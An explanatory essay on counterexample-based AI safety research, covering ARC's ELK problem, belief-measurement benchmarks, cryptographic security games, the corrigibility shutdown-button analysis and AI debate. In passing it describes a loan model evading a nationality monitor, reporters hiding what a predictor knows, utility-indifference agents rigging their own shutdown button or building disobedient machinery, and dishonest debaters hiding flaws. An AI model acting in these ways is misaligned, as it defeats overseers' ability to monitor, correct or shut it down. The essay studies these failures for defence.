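ARC's statement of the ELK problem starts from the "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would train without any safeguards. A successful scheme produces a model that does the same job and can also answer questions in ordinary language. This model must take about as much computation to train as the benchmark, run about as fast, and have a similar loss on the original task. It must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another one.

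Whether a story counts as a counterexample depends on how much computation the proposal is allowed to use. The breaker defeated the proposal to teach people new science by arguing that the computation might run out first. That argument would not work against a builder who had promised only a method that works with unlimited computation. A builder who responds by asking for more computation is making a new proposal, which may be useful, but the counterexample still defeats the original one.

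ARC also limits the questions the model has to answer. In what it calls "narrow" ELK, they must already mean something to people and have a right answer that would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a man called Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and the machines nudge a neuron so that he says 7. If she asks the AI why he said 7, ARC accepts the answer "randomness", because people have no better explanation of such choices. But suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and a machine works out the answer and makes him say "Paris". People do have an explanation for such answers, which is that the person remembers the fact. Here that explanation is false, so an AI that says Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it at school is plainly wrong. The Paris case would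 refute a scheme for narrow ELK, while the random number would not.

This limit leaves some real dangers outside the claim. In another of ARC's examples, someone who wants more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote their life to making them. Narrow ELK would not detect this manipulation. ARC hopes to deal with it separately, by comparing the many futures that looked equally good to the viewer beforehand. In most of them, the viewer sees a different advertisement and never comes to care about paperclips. A breaker who raises the advertisement has found a problem that somebody must solve, but has not refuted the scheme.

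### Agreeing on the test case

ARC accepts any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, even an unlikely one. However, the players also share some assumptions about how training works, and a test case that ignores them does not defeat the builder.

This is why ARC sets aside the reporter that outputs "banana" in 2022. The builder's first proposal was only to train on easy questions, which, read literally, gives no reason to prefer a sensible reporter to this one. But a training method that favored none of the functions that fit its data could not be expected to work on any new input. Practical methods do favor some functions, for example because developers stop training early or limit the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Christiano and colleagues take this for granted at first and discuss it properly only when the builder starts adding penalties.

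A preference for simpler reporters excludes the banana reporter, because it is a correct reporter with an extra rule about the date. The builder cannot rely on this preference to exclude the human simulator, which does not contain a direct translator and may be simpler than one. A breaker could still make the banana story admissible by explaining why training would favour the extra rule, perhaps because it improves performance on some of the data.

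### Failures that nobody disputes

To defeat a scheme for ELK, the breaker has to establish three things about the trained model:

- **It understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that would clarify the words.
- **Its answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should usually be about something concrete that people can easily understand, and the case should be a typical one.
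- **It knows that the answer is wrong.** This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event and also denies that the event happened.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and leaves with the real one, but the reporter says the diamond is still in the room. Anyone who knows the facts will call this answer wrong. Now suppose the thief replaces the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one, over many years. By the end the thief has all the original material, but there is still a diamond on the pedestal. Owners could disagree about whether this is theft or maintenance. Christiano and colleagues avoid such cases because the builder could defend the reporter by arguing about what makes something the same diamond.

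The breaker can sometimes make a borderline case decisive by asking a different question. In ARC's example, somebody replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, using identical-looking parts. People may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but if the AI says that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, it is wrong on any view of sameness. The breaker should therefore ask why the chair looks as it did a minute ago. ARC takes a similar approach to a strawberry that an AI has built from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but people can ask whether this one grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of an earlier one, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

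Some concepts can't support a decisive counterexample. Imagine people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern these people have noticed. If a terrorist got the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, ARC would like the AI to say that miasma was not the cause. But ARC would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the people's idea of miasma is too vague to give a clear verdict.

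A model's motives can be as hard to determine as the identity of a diamond. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarises each application, and another copy uses the summary to decide on it. The training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any summary that mentions nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which gets past the monitor.

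This case clearly refutes the claim that the monitor keeps nationality from influencing the summaries. It is much less clear whether it refutes the claim that the model never engages in strategic deception, a term Smith and colleagues reserve for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The model might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex because the task is so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell. Researchers could vary what the model has reason to believe about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

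### When a model "knows better"

The word "knows" causes the most trouble in ELK. Christiano and colleagues don't define it, but they list features that together would strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. Let Z be the fact the question is about, A the model's answer, and A′ the better answer.

1. The question is plainly about Z, in this case and in all the relevant training examples.
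2. A and A′ are very different. If they are estimates, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty.
3. Z has observable effects that people roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words. It would answer correctly wherever people could judge Z for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
5. Z matters to the model's original task, so that a good output would be very different if Z were different.
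6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model has a lower loss because of this.
7. In this particular case, the model's output has a much lower loss than it would have in some alternative world where A was the better answer, and this is because of the same feature.

In the case of the stolen diamond, the thief tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The predictor forecasts a steady picture of a diamond, and the reporter's answer is that nobody has covered the camera. Z is whether something covers the lens. The question is concrete, its two answers are opposites, and people understand what a photograph over a lens would do. The predictor has to track the photograph to forecast the video, because with the diamond gone and the lens uncovered, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast would have been badly wrong. The case has every feature on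 the list, as long as the model also understands the ordinary words in the question.

The case fits the list less well if the owner asks about the diamond instead of the camera. A perfect photograph produces the same video whether or not the diamond is behind it, so the forecast would be just as accurate if the diamond had never moved. On a strict reading, the case therefore fails the last item on the list, as does a perfect fake, one of ARC's own standard examples. The predictor may still know about the theft, since ARC does not claim that every item is necessary, but a careful breaker would do better to ask about the camera.

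ARC claims only that a case with all these features is compelling evidence against a scheme. It can imagine a case with all of them where the model still, intuitively, did not know better, and the builder could then argue this. ARC also does not know how to test whether an arbitrary model has the features. It says that until somebody solves the problem, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

### Filling in the details

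When the players ask for more detail, they sometimes find that a story is impossible. Christiano has described this happening to one of his own stories, an objection to imitative generalisation, which searches for the picture of the world with which people would predict best. He imagined an AI that predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. The training data are on a computer, so the AI can read them from the simulated atoms of that computer without working out which atoms make up a person. People who adopted the AI's model could predict the data as well as the AI does. Adding a claim about how atoms relate to people would not improve their predictions, and it would make the model less probable because the model would claim more. The search would therefore leave out the facts that people care about.

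This story contradicts itself. The computer that runs the simulation is also part of the world that the AI has to predict, and no computer can simulate itself and its surroundings in that much detail. Christiano gave up this version but soon found one without the contradiction. The AI could model some of the world in rough, high-level terms and still rely mostly on concepts that are lower-level than ours, or simply alien. The demand for detail had removed an impossible assumption, but the objection still held, because people who adopted the AI's model would again have no reason to add the facts they care about.

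ARC's most precise test case is the Game of Life, which it uses as a counterexample to the penalty on complexity. Christiano and colleagues have no general account of what a direct translator should do with an arbitrary predictor, or of why a correct translation must exist. A breaker can construct a counterexample without such an account by choosing a world in which the correct translation is obvious.

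In the Game of Life, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. People infer objects from the number of live cells in each block of the grid and tell them apart by size and behaviour. An A has four cells and stays still, a B has three and moves back and forth, and a D has five and travels diagonally. People also know how often the objects form. For example, a patch of random activity decays into an A on 5% of steps and into a B on 3%.

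The predictor considers all the histories of the grid that obey the rules. It discards those that conflict with the counts so far and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. Let P(c) be the resulting probability of a history c. Every question asks how likely it is that a particular object is at a particular place and time. The direct translator looks for the object's exact pattern of cells and answers

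T = Σ P(c) × t(c)

where t(c) is 1 if the pattern is there in history c and 0 if it is not. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see in each history and answers

H = Σ P(c) × h(c)

where h(c) is the probability that people would give to the object's presence after seeing those counts.

Suppose a block settles at 12 live cells, which could be three As or four Bs. If people judge only by how often each object forms, they will think three As about 150 times as likely, because 0.05³ is about 150 times 0.03⁴. But the predictor knows the rules for individual cells and may have worked out from earlier counts that there are four Bs. In that case, if someone asks whether the block contains an A, the direct translator's answer is "almost certainly not" and the human simulator's is "almost certainly". Nobody can dispute that the human simulator's answer is wrong, because an A is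 an exact pattern of cells, or dispute what the predictor knows, because that is a list of histories and their probabilities.

ARC is less exact about why training would produce the human simulator. Its argument that the human simulator could be simpler depends on an unproved assumption about how quickly each reporter's complexity grows. ARC makes a similar assumption about computation time, because the direct translator has to check every cell of a pattern, while people's observations become coarser as the objects grow. In the pseudocode, the function for human inference mistakenly starts from the predictor's prior probabilities instead of the human ones. A reader can easily see what ARC meant, but a fully formal standard could not rely on readers to correct such mistakes.

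### Working without a definition of knowledge

Christiano and colleagues argue that researchers can make progress on ELK before anyone has defined knowledge. Step by step, the argument is:

1. To reject a scheme, a breaker needs only one case in which the trained model gives a bad answer and knows better.
2. People can recognise some of these cases without a definition of knowledge.
3. Every scheme so far has such a case.
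4. Researchers can therefore reject every scheme so far without a definition.
5. If they reach a scheme for which people can only debate whether the model really knew, they will have made significant progress, and can worry about the definition then.

The argument is convincing as long as the failures are crude. The human simulator gives wrong answers even when the question is simple and the predictor understands the world well, so a subtle theory of knowledge would not change the verdict. But the claim that every scheme has a clear counterexample is safe only for schemes definite enough to attack. ARC also describes several approaches it finds more exciting than the ones it defeats, and says that these have no clear counterexamples. It adds that they are less concrete, which may be why.

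The weakest step is the assumption that a debatable case is a sign of progress. Failures might become debatable because the scheme is better, or because the model is harder to understand. For example, there may be a predictor in which nobody can identify any feature that tracks the diamond. If the thief takes the diamond and the reporter indicates that it is safe, the owner has lost the diamond even though the breaker cannot show that the predictor represented the theft.

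ARC's partial reply is that narrow ELK may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. An AI would therefore never need to answer unclear questions correctly. But in the case of the unreadable predictor, the question is clear and only the model's knowledge is in doubt. An AI could report that people are safe when they are dead, and researchers could still disagree about whether it had concealed the truth or made a mistake. They would have to settle this to judge whether the scheme had succeeded, and to do so they would need the account of knowledge that ARC postponed. ARC calls its reliance on judgement "unsatisfying", and does not expect a formal definition until somebody has solved the problem.

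### Newer tests for belief and knowledge

Researchers have since proposed tests for what a language model believes or knows. A useful check on each test is whether it would detect the human simulator.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures lying, treats a model as holding a belief when its answers to related questions agree. Larger models pass this consistency check more often. The human simulator would also pass, because a person fooled by the photograph gives consistent answers about the diamond. The simulator would then count as firmly believing that the diamond is safe, and the check would not detect what the predictor has represented.

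Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set a harder test. They ask whether a single number z between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief in something, can predict many different responses. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, of which three asked how likely something was and thirteen asked for a decision. Some of the prompts posed the same choice in different words. For example, a model might have to act if the probability was above one third, or treat a missed case as twice as costly as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet at 2 to 1. For decisions, they assumed that

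log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

with β above zero, so that a model is more likely to act when its belief is stronger.

For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from one kind of response and use it to rank responses of the other kind correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, the answer to a single request for a numerical probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for describing how these models make simple decisions, although Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. But the human simulator would also do well here, since all its responses would follow from the fooled person's belief. The method would find that belief and miss the knowledge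 that the responses leave out, which is what ELK is about.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can depend on how it happens to reason in a given run. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A breaker who says that a model "knew better" may therefore have to specify which run.

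A test of the model's internals comes closer to ELK. *Inside-Out* (2025) says a model has hidden knowledge if some internal function ranks possible answers more accurately than any external function, meaning one that relies on what the model expresses. A predictor with a human simulator attached could meet this definition, because a direct translator would be such an internal function. But researchers can measure accuracy only if they know the right answers, and in ELK's hard cases they don't. The definition also requires only that the function exist, while ARC's checklist requires that the model's performance depend on the feature in question. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) is closer to ARC here because it treats tacit knowledge as a possible cause of a model's behaviour, so researchers might be able to change the behaviour by overwriting the knowledge.

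*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for an internal representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, use by the model, and uniformity across subjects. Coherence alone is too weak, because many structures inside a model are likely to be roughly coherent. Uniformity offers more hope for ELK, because if a model represents belief the same way across subjects, researchers could find the representation using questions they can answer, then use it to read the model's beliefs on questions they can't. But this resembles the builder's opening proposal, and the breaker can similarly reply that a representation of what a person would believe could also be uniform, and would be accurate on every question people can check.

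Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by implanting a belief in a model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted facts in models and tested how general and robust the resulting beliefs were, and whether their internal representations resembled those of genuine beliefs. Training a model on synthetic documents, a method called SDF, did well on all three tests, while stating the fact in a prompt or editing the model's internals produced shallower or less reliable changes. The experiments covered only isolated facts, and it is uncertain how well the methods will work on more capable models.

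Smith and colleagues doubt that specially trained models remove the difficulty, because researchers still have to work out what those models believe and are trying to do. They also show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. They think the facts about current models may not even determine what the models believe. If so, some disputes about whether a model knew better have no answer, and the breaker can only look for a clearer case.

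## Definitions precise enough for failure to be proved

ARC put off defining knowledge and relied on people to recognise a failure when they saw one. Christiano has pointed out that modern cryptography began similarly. Cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and gradually turned them into definitions such as semantic security. (They still go back to stories, he adds, when they need a new definition.) Semantic security means, roughly, that an eavesdropper can't work out anything about a message from its encrypted form that they couldn't have worked out without it. With a definition this exact, a breaker can prove that a scheme fails, and a builder can sometimes prove that it is secure.

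### The chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent of semantic security, a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds a secret key:

1. The challenger picks a key at random.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages they like and gets back the encrypted versions, called ciphertexts.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and sends the ciphertext to the attacker.
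5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of the same two messages, and then guesses which one the challenger picked.

Anyone can be right half the time by guessing blindly, so the attacker's score counts only what they achieve beyond that:

advantage = 2 × |P(right guess) − ½|

The advantage is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for an attacker who is always right. A scheme is secure under this definition if every attacker with a feasible amount of computation has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every number c as the key length k grows.

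Suppose a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker asks for the encryption of "north", then submits "north" and "south" as the two messages. If the challenger's ciphertext matches the earlier one, the attacker answers "north", and otherwise "south". The answer is always right, because the two messages must have different ciphertexts for the recipient to tell them apart. The attacker's advantage is 1, so the scheme fails the definition however it works internally. Cryptographers avoid the problem by using fresh randomness in every encryption.

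Owners of the SmartVault could argue about whether a diamond with replaced atoms was still their diamond. The "north" attack can't be disputed in that way, because the builder agreed to the rules of the game in advance and anyone can check the reasoning.

### A secure scheme that loses the money

Counter mode, a popular encryption method, can pass this game. The sender picks a random starting number and uses the key to turn it and the numbers after it into a long string of random-looking bits, called a pad. Wherever the pad has a 1, the sender flips the matching bit of the message. The sender transmits the result with the starting number, and the recipient, who has the same key, rebuilds the pad and flips the bits back. If no feasible attacker can tell the pad from truly random bits, one can prove that no feasible attacker has more than a negligible advantage in the game.

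Suppose a bank sends the message "PAY 100" in this way. In the standard computer code for text, the digit 1 is 00110001 and the digit 9 is 00111001, so they differ in a single bit. An attacker who knows where the first digit comes in the message can flip that bit of the ciphertext, and the recipient will decrypt it as "PAY 900". The bank loses 800 even though the scheme's guarantee held completely, since the attacker learned nothing about the message or the key.

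The "north" attack and the altered payment are counterexamples to different claims. The "north" attack refutes the mathematical claim that a particular scheme meets the definition. The altered payment refutes the claim that the definition covers what people want from encryption. For this second refutation, the critic needs a verdict that the altered payment is a failure, just as Diogenes needed the verdict that his chicken was not a man. A cryptographer could consistently reply that the definition was only about secrecy, though this would not persuade the bank.

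Cryptographers responded by adding stronger definitions. In one, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they have to identify. An attacker can always win this game against counter mode by flipping one bit of the challenger's ciphertext, asking for the decryption of the altered version, and flipping the same bit back in the answer to recover the message. This turns the complaint about the payment into a proof that counter mode fails the stronger definition. Builders can repair the scheme by attaching a tag, computed with another secret key, that lets the recipient reject any altered ciphertext.

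People don't always change a definition when they find a case like this. Both games require the two messages to have the same length, because most practical encryption doesn't hide length and would otherwise fail. If someone encrypts votes as "yes" and "no", an eavesdropper can read every vote from the length of its ciphertext, even if the scheme passes both games. Cryptographers generally keep the equal-length rule and leave users to pad their messages. ARC made a similar choice when it left the paperclip advertisement outside narrow ELK.

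### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to state a safety property of AI systems with similar precision. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they study a small part of this, a button that should make an agent shut down. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome, and takes the action with the highest utility on average. The programmers have written one utility function, U_N, for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function U that meets five requirements:

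1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

In the model, the agent acts once, finds out whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its normal work. If the reward for shutting down is 2, it will give up some utility to keep people away from the button. If the reward is 20, it will try to get the button pressed, and might do harm on purpose to alarm the programmers into pressing it. A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only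 until the agent's expectations changed. If it won the lottery, for example, it could expect more from carrying on, and would again have a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

The programmers might instead add penalties for deception and for blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this because an agent that still has an incentive to mislead its programmers would search for unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. The agent itself would then be looking for cases like the altered payment, which satisfy the definition but defeat its purpose.

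#### Paying the agent to be indifferent

A more promising idea is to adjust the reward so that the agent never cares whether anyone presses the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI with ordinary goals has a reason to take control of the detonator or of the person, and Armstrong considers what would change if it were indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives compensation f(a), which depends on its first action a:

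- U = U_N if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does
- f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E is the agent's expected value. The first part of the compensation makes up for the work the agent would have done, and the second cancels the utility it expects from U_S. For any first action a, the agent therefore expects the same utility, E[U_N | no press, a], with or without a press.

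Soares and colleagues prove several good properties of this function. After a press, the compensation is fixed, so the agent can improve its score only by shutting down, which is what U_S rewards. Before a press, the agent will not sacrifice any U_N merely to change the probability of a press. The first requirement holds, and the second and third seem to hold too.

The fourth fails. In their example, the agent is starting a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. It can make the machines obey the button, at a small cost in time, or leave this out. With some invented numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

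| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the button. The penalty of 1,000 for failing to stop them has no effect, because the compensation rises by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the penalty. The result is especially damaging because the first aim listed in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which describes the same line of research, is that the AI should want to keep the switch working, even when it could modify itself.

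Another counterexample uses a coin. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing, so if it just watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could first build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the compensation brings the value of a press up to 10 as well. The agent therefore expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. This breaks the third requirement, because the agent has arranged for its own button to be pressed. It does so because the formula rewards it as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. If an arm already existed that pressed the button after heads, the agent would want to remove it, which breaks the second requirement. In a more dangerous case, an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something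 destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would press the button for it.

These failures are consistent with the proof that the agent won't give up any U_N to influence the button, because the proof concerns actions that sacrifice some U_N and change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues use such actions to represent manipulation, but warn that some of them aren't manipulation and that some manipulation doesn't fit the description. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a successor obedient, and this might reassure the programmers enough to leave the button alone. That fits the mathematical description but is not manipulation. Building the arm is the kind of interference the programmers wanted to rule out, but it doesn't fit the description because, by the agent's calculation, it sacrifices nothing and gains 5.

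#### Requirements that conflict

Soares and colleagues think the coin problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause instead of what they are evidence for. They leave the details to later work. They also mention that a version by Armstrong avoids the failure with the machinery, but that his agent still behaves as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

The machinery case is harder to repair because it exposes a conflict between the requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button must take the saving of 1, but keeping its machines obedient means giving up that saving, so no function can meet both requirements. Somebody has to decide how much U_N the agent should sacrifice to keep the button working. The sacrifice should have a limit, because an agent told to give up as much as it takes might use enormous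 resources repeatedly checking that it could still be switched off.

People using the mathematics therefore have to ask again what they wanted. They face the same question about U_S, which the model takes as given. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might require parts of the agent to run for days. Either could be what "shut down" ought to mean. Soares and colleagues present the model as a toy, and say that whatever framework researchers eventually use for corrigibility will probably look nothing like it.

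### Debates that nobody can win honestly

A correct theorem can also rest on an assumption that makes it much less useful than it looks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. In the mathematical version, one debater supports a claim with smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach something the judge can check directly. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can reach the right answer even when the full argument would be far too long to read.

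Perfect play requires unlimited computation. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but researchers hoped that clever debaters would come close enough to perfect play. Two years later, Barnes and Christiano called this hope "overly optimistic" in *Debate update*. They had tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

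The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that is easy to show is not prime but extremely hard to factor. The honest debater says it is not prime, citing a quick test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could always say which one could factor the number by repeating the question with different values of X. So the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either argument.

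Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They are more worried about ordinary subjects. For all the physics questions they had been studying, they could construct dishonest arguments that they could not tell from honest ones. To construct one, you choose a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong, argue that it supports your answer, and repeat. If your answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about once in a thousand times. At least one is almost certainly false, but you don't know which, so studying your behaviour won't help your opponent find it.

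The judge also can't simply reject long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument in the experiments had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on its smallest claims, which is a lot to ask of a person.

The 2018 theorem still holds, but these cases show that "honesty wins between debaters with unlimited computation" is the wrong property to aim for, much as secrecy alone was the wrong property for the bank. A trainer needs the honest debater to win with roughly as much computation as the dishonest one.

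#### Letting the honest side be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, prove a result of this kind for a different set of rules. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument for the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true and doesn't have to find a mistake. The prover then picks a claim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains if the next round's estimates move in the predicted direction, and loses if they move the other way. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

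In the large-number example, the prover splits the possible values of the number's smaller prime factor into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. The estimator answers that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover can gain much from this only by knowing which range contains the factor. A prover who doesn't know will most likely pick an empty range, for which the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten as well, the estimates in the next round will typically be wrong by about one point. The estimator thus keeps the prover's gain small without finding the factor.

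The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the argument and ρ (rho) a measure of how fragile its steps are, as explained below.

- An honest prover who can answer every smaller claim in a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, even one with unlimited computation.
- Against any prover, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the average payoff down to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where P is the probability that the prover's answer is correct and η (eta) is a small number.

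A prover who lies more often has a smaller P and so a lower ceiling. Making η smaller requires a larger estimator. From these two parts, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive that if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, where the estimator has adapted fully to the prover's strategy, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly.

#### What the theorem assumes

The number ρ comes from a condition called stability. Suppose each smaller claim has a chance of at most ε (epsilon) of being judged wrongly. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance of getting its conclusion wrong is then at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion always changes,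 so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten essential steps and one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10.

A stable argument makes training much more practical. If the old kind of debate has three rounds with ten claims each, and the opponent picks claims at random, it takes about 10³ = 1,000 debates to catch a single hidden flaw. Under the new rules, it takes closer to 4³ = 64 debates if ρ is 4, but there is no improvement if ρ is 10.

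This condition excludes some good arguments. A long mathematical proof may be correct, and both debaters may know it, but if every step is essential and no sturdier argument exists, the prover can lose. The rules are deliberately cautious because the estimator can't distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to support mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check, and keep debate for the looser evidence found in science. The mathematical proof would be a counterexample if a builder had promised a method for every question the AI can answer, but not if the builder had promised only that false arguments aren't rewarded.

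A breaker can also examine the proof's other assumptions. The size of the estimator depends on the number of claims per round, q, through a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is already more than a billion when q is 10. This is only an upper limit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small fixed number, but an estimator that much larger could be hard to call "comparable". The proof also builds its estimator by correcting it repeatedly against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but finding it is left to ordinary training. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The last round treats human judgement as correct, so systematic human errors remain an open problem, as does the possibility that debaters will hide information in the claims they choose.

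The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability with conditional probabilities (the chance of one claim given the others), and the proof failed. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, corrected the definition to use the separate probability of each claim, and became co-authors of the revised paper. They could point to the exact condition that had failed, and everyone involved could agree that it had.

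### A statement that must not be true too easily

The cases so far concern definitions that admit something bad. A formal statement can also miss its purpose by being trivially true, and ARC has had to guard against this in its later research. ARC wants to explain how trained neural networks perform so well on their training data. It hopes to use such explanations, for example, to notice when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason, as the SmartVault's predictor does when a photograph covers the camera. But such explanations may not always exist.

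*A computational no-coincidence principle*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why. ARC shares this belief and extends it to neural networks. Researchers ARC has talked to disagree about the principle, and the words "apparently outrageous" make it hard to argue about, so ARC looked for a version that could be true or false.

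The result is a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so there would be about a thousand such outputs on average. The chance of getting none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is effectively zero. Yet some circuits have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, so it is easy to see why P holds.

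The conjecture is that a fast checking procedure V exists which takes a circuit and a short string of advice, and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property P, some short advice makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. It only has to point to something unusual in the circuit that could account for P. It doesn't have to prove that the circuit has P, and V may accept some circuits that don't.

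#### Earlier versions

ARC tried simpler statements first and found fault with each. One was about counting triangles in a network of points and lines, where a surprisingly large number would be the coincidence. According to a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, this version turned out to be true, but for the uninteresting reason that the setting was too simple for the coincidences to need much explaining.

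Another version was about ordinary circuits with a single output, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. Under some natural ways of generating random circuits, most of them give the same output for every input, so there is no coincidence to explain. Even without that problem, V could satisfy the conjecture without reading any advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1. ARC then made the coincidence the absence of one particular output among many, which running the circuit a few times cannot reliably detect. Finally, it switched to reversible circuits, which behave much more like random scramblers.

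A breaker usually tries to show that a builder's claim is false. Here, the procedure that runs the circuit a few times is a problem because it would help to show that the claim is true. ARC wanted a statement that could be true only if explanations exist, and the procedure makes it true without any. ARC says it would want to revise the conjecture again if someone found a similar trick for the current version. According to Hilton, a researcher at ARC, it would also do so if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits turned out to have property P. Having property P would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would probably have to abandon the statement.

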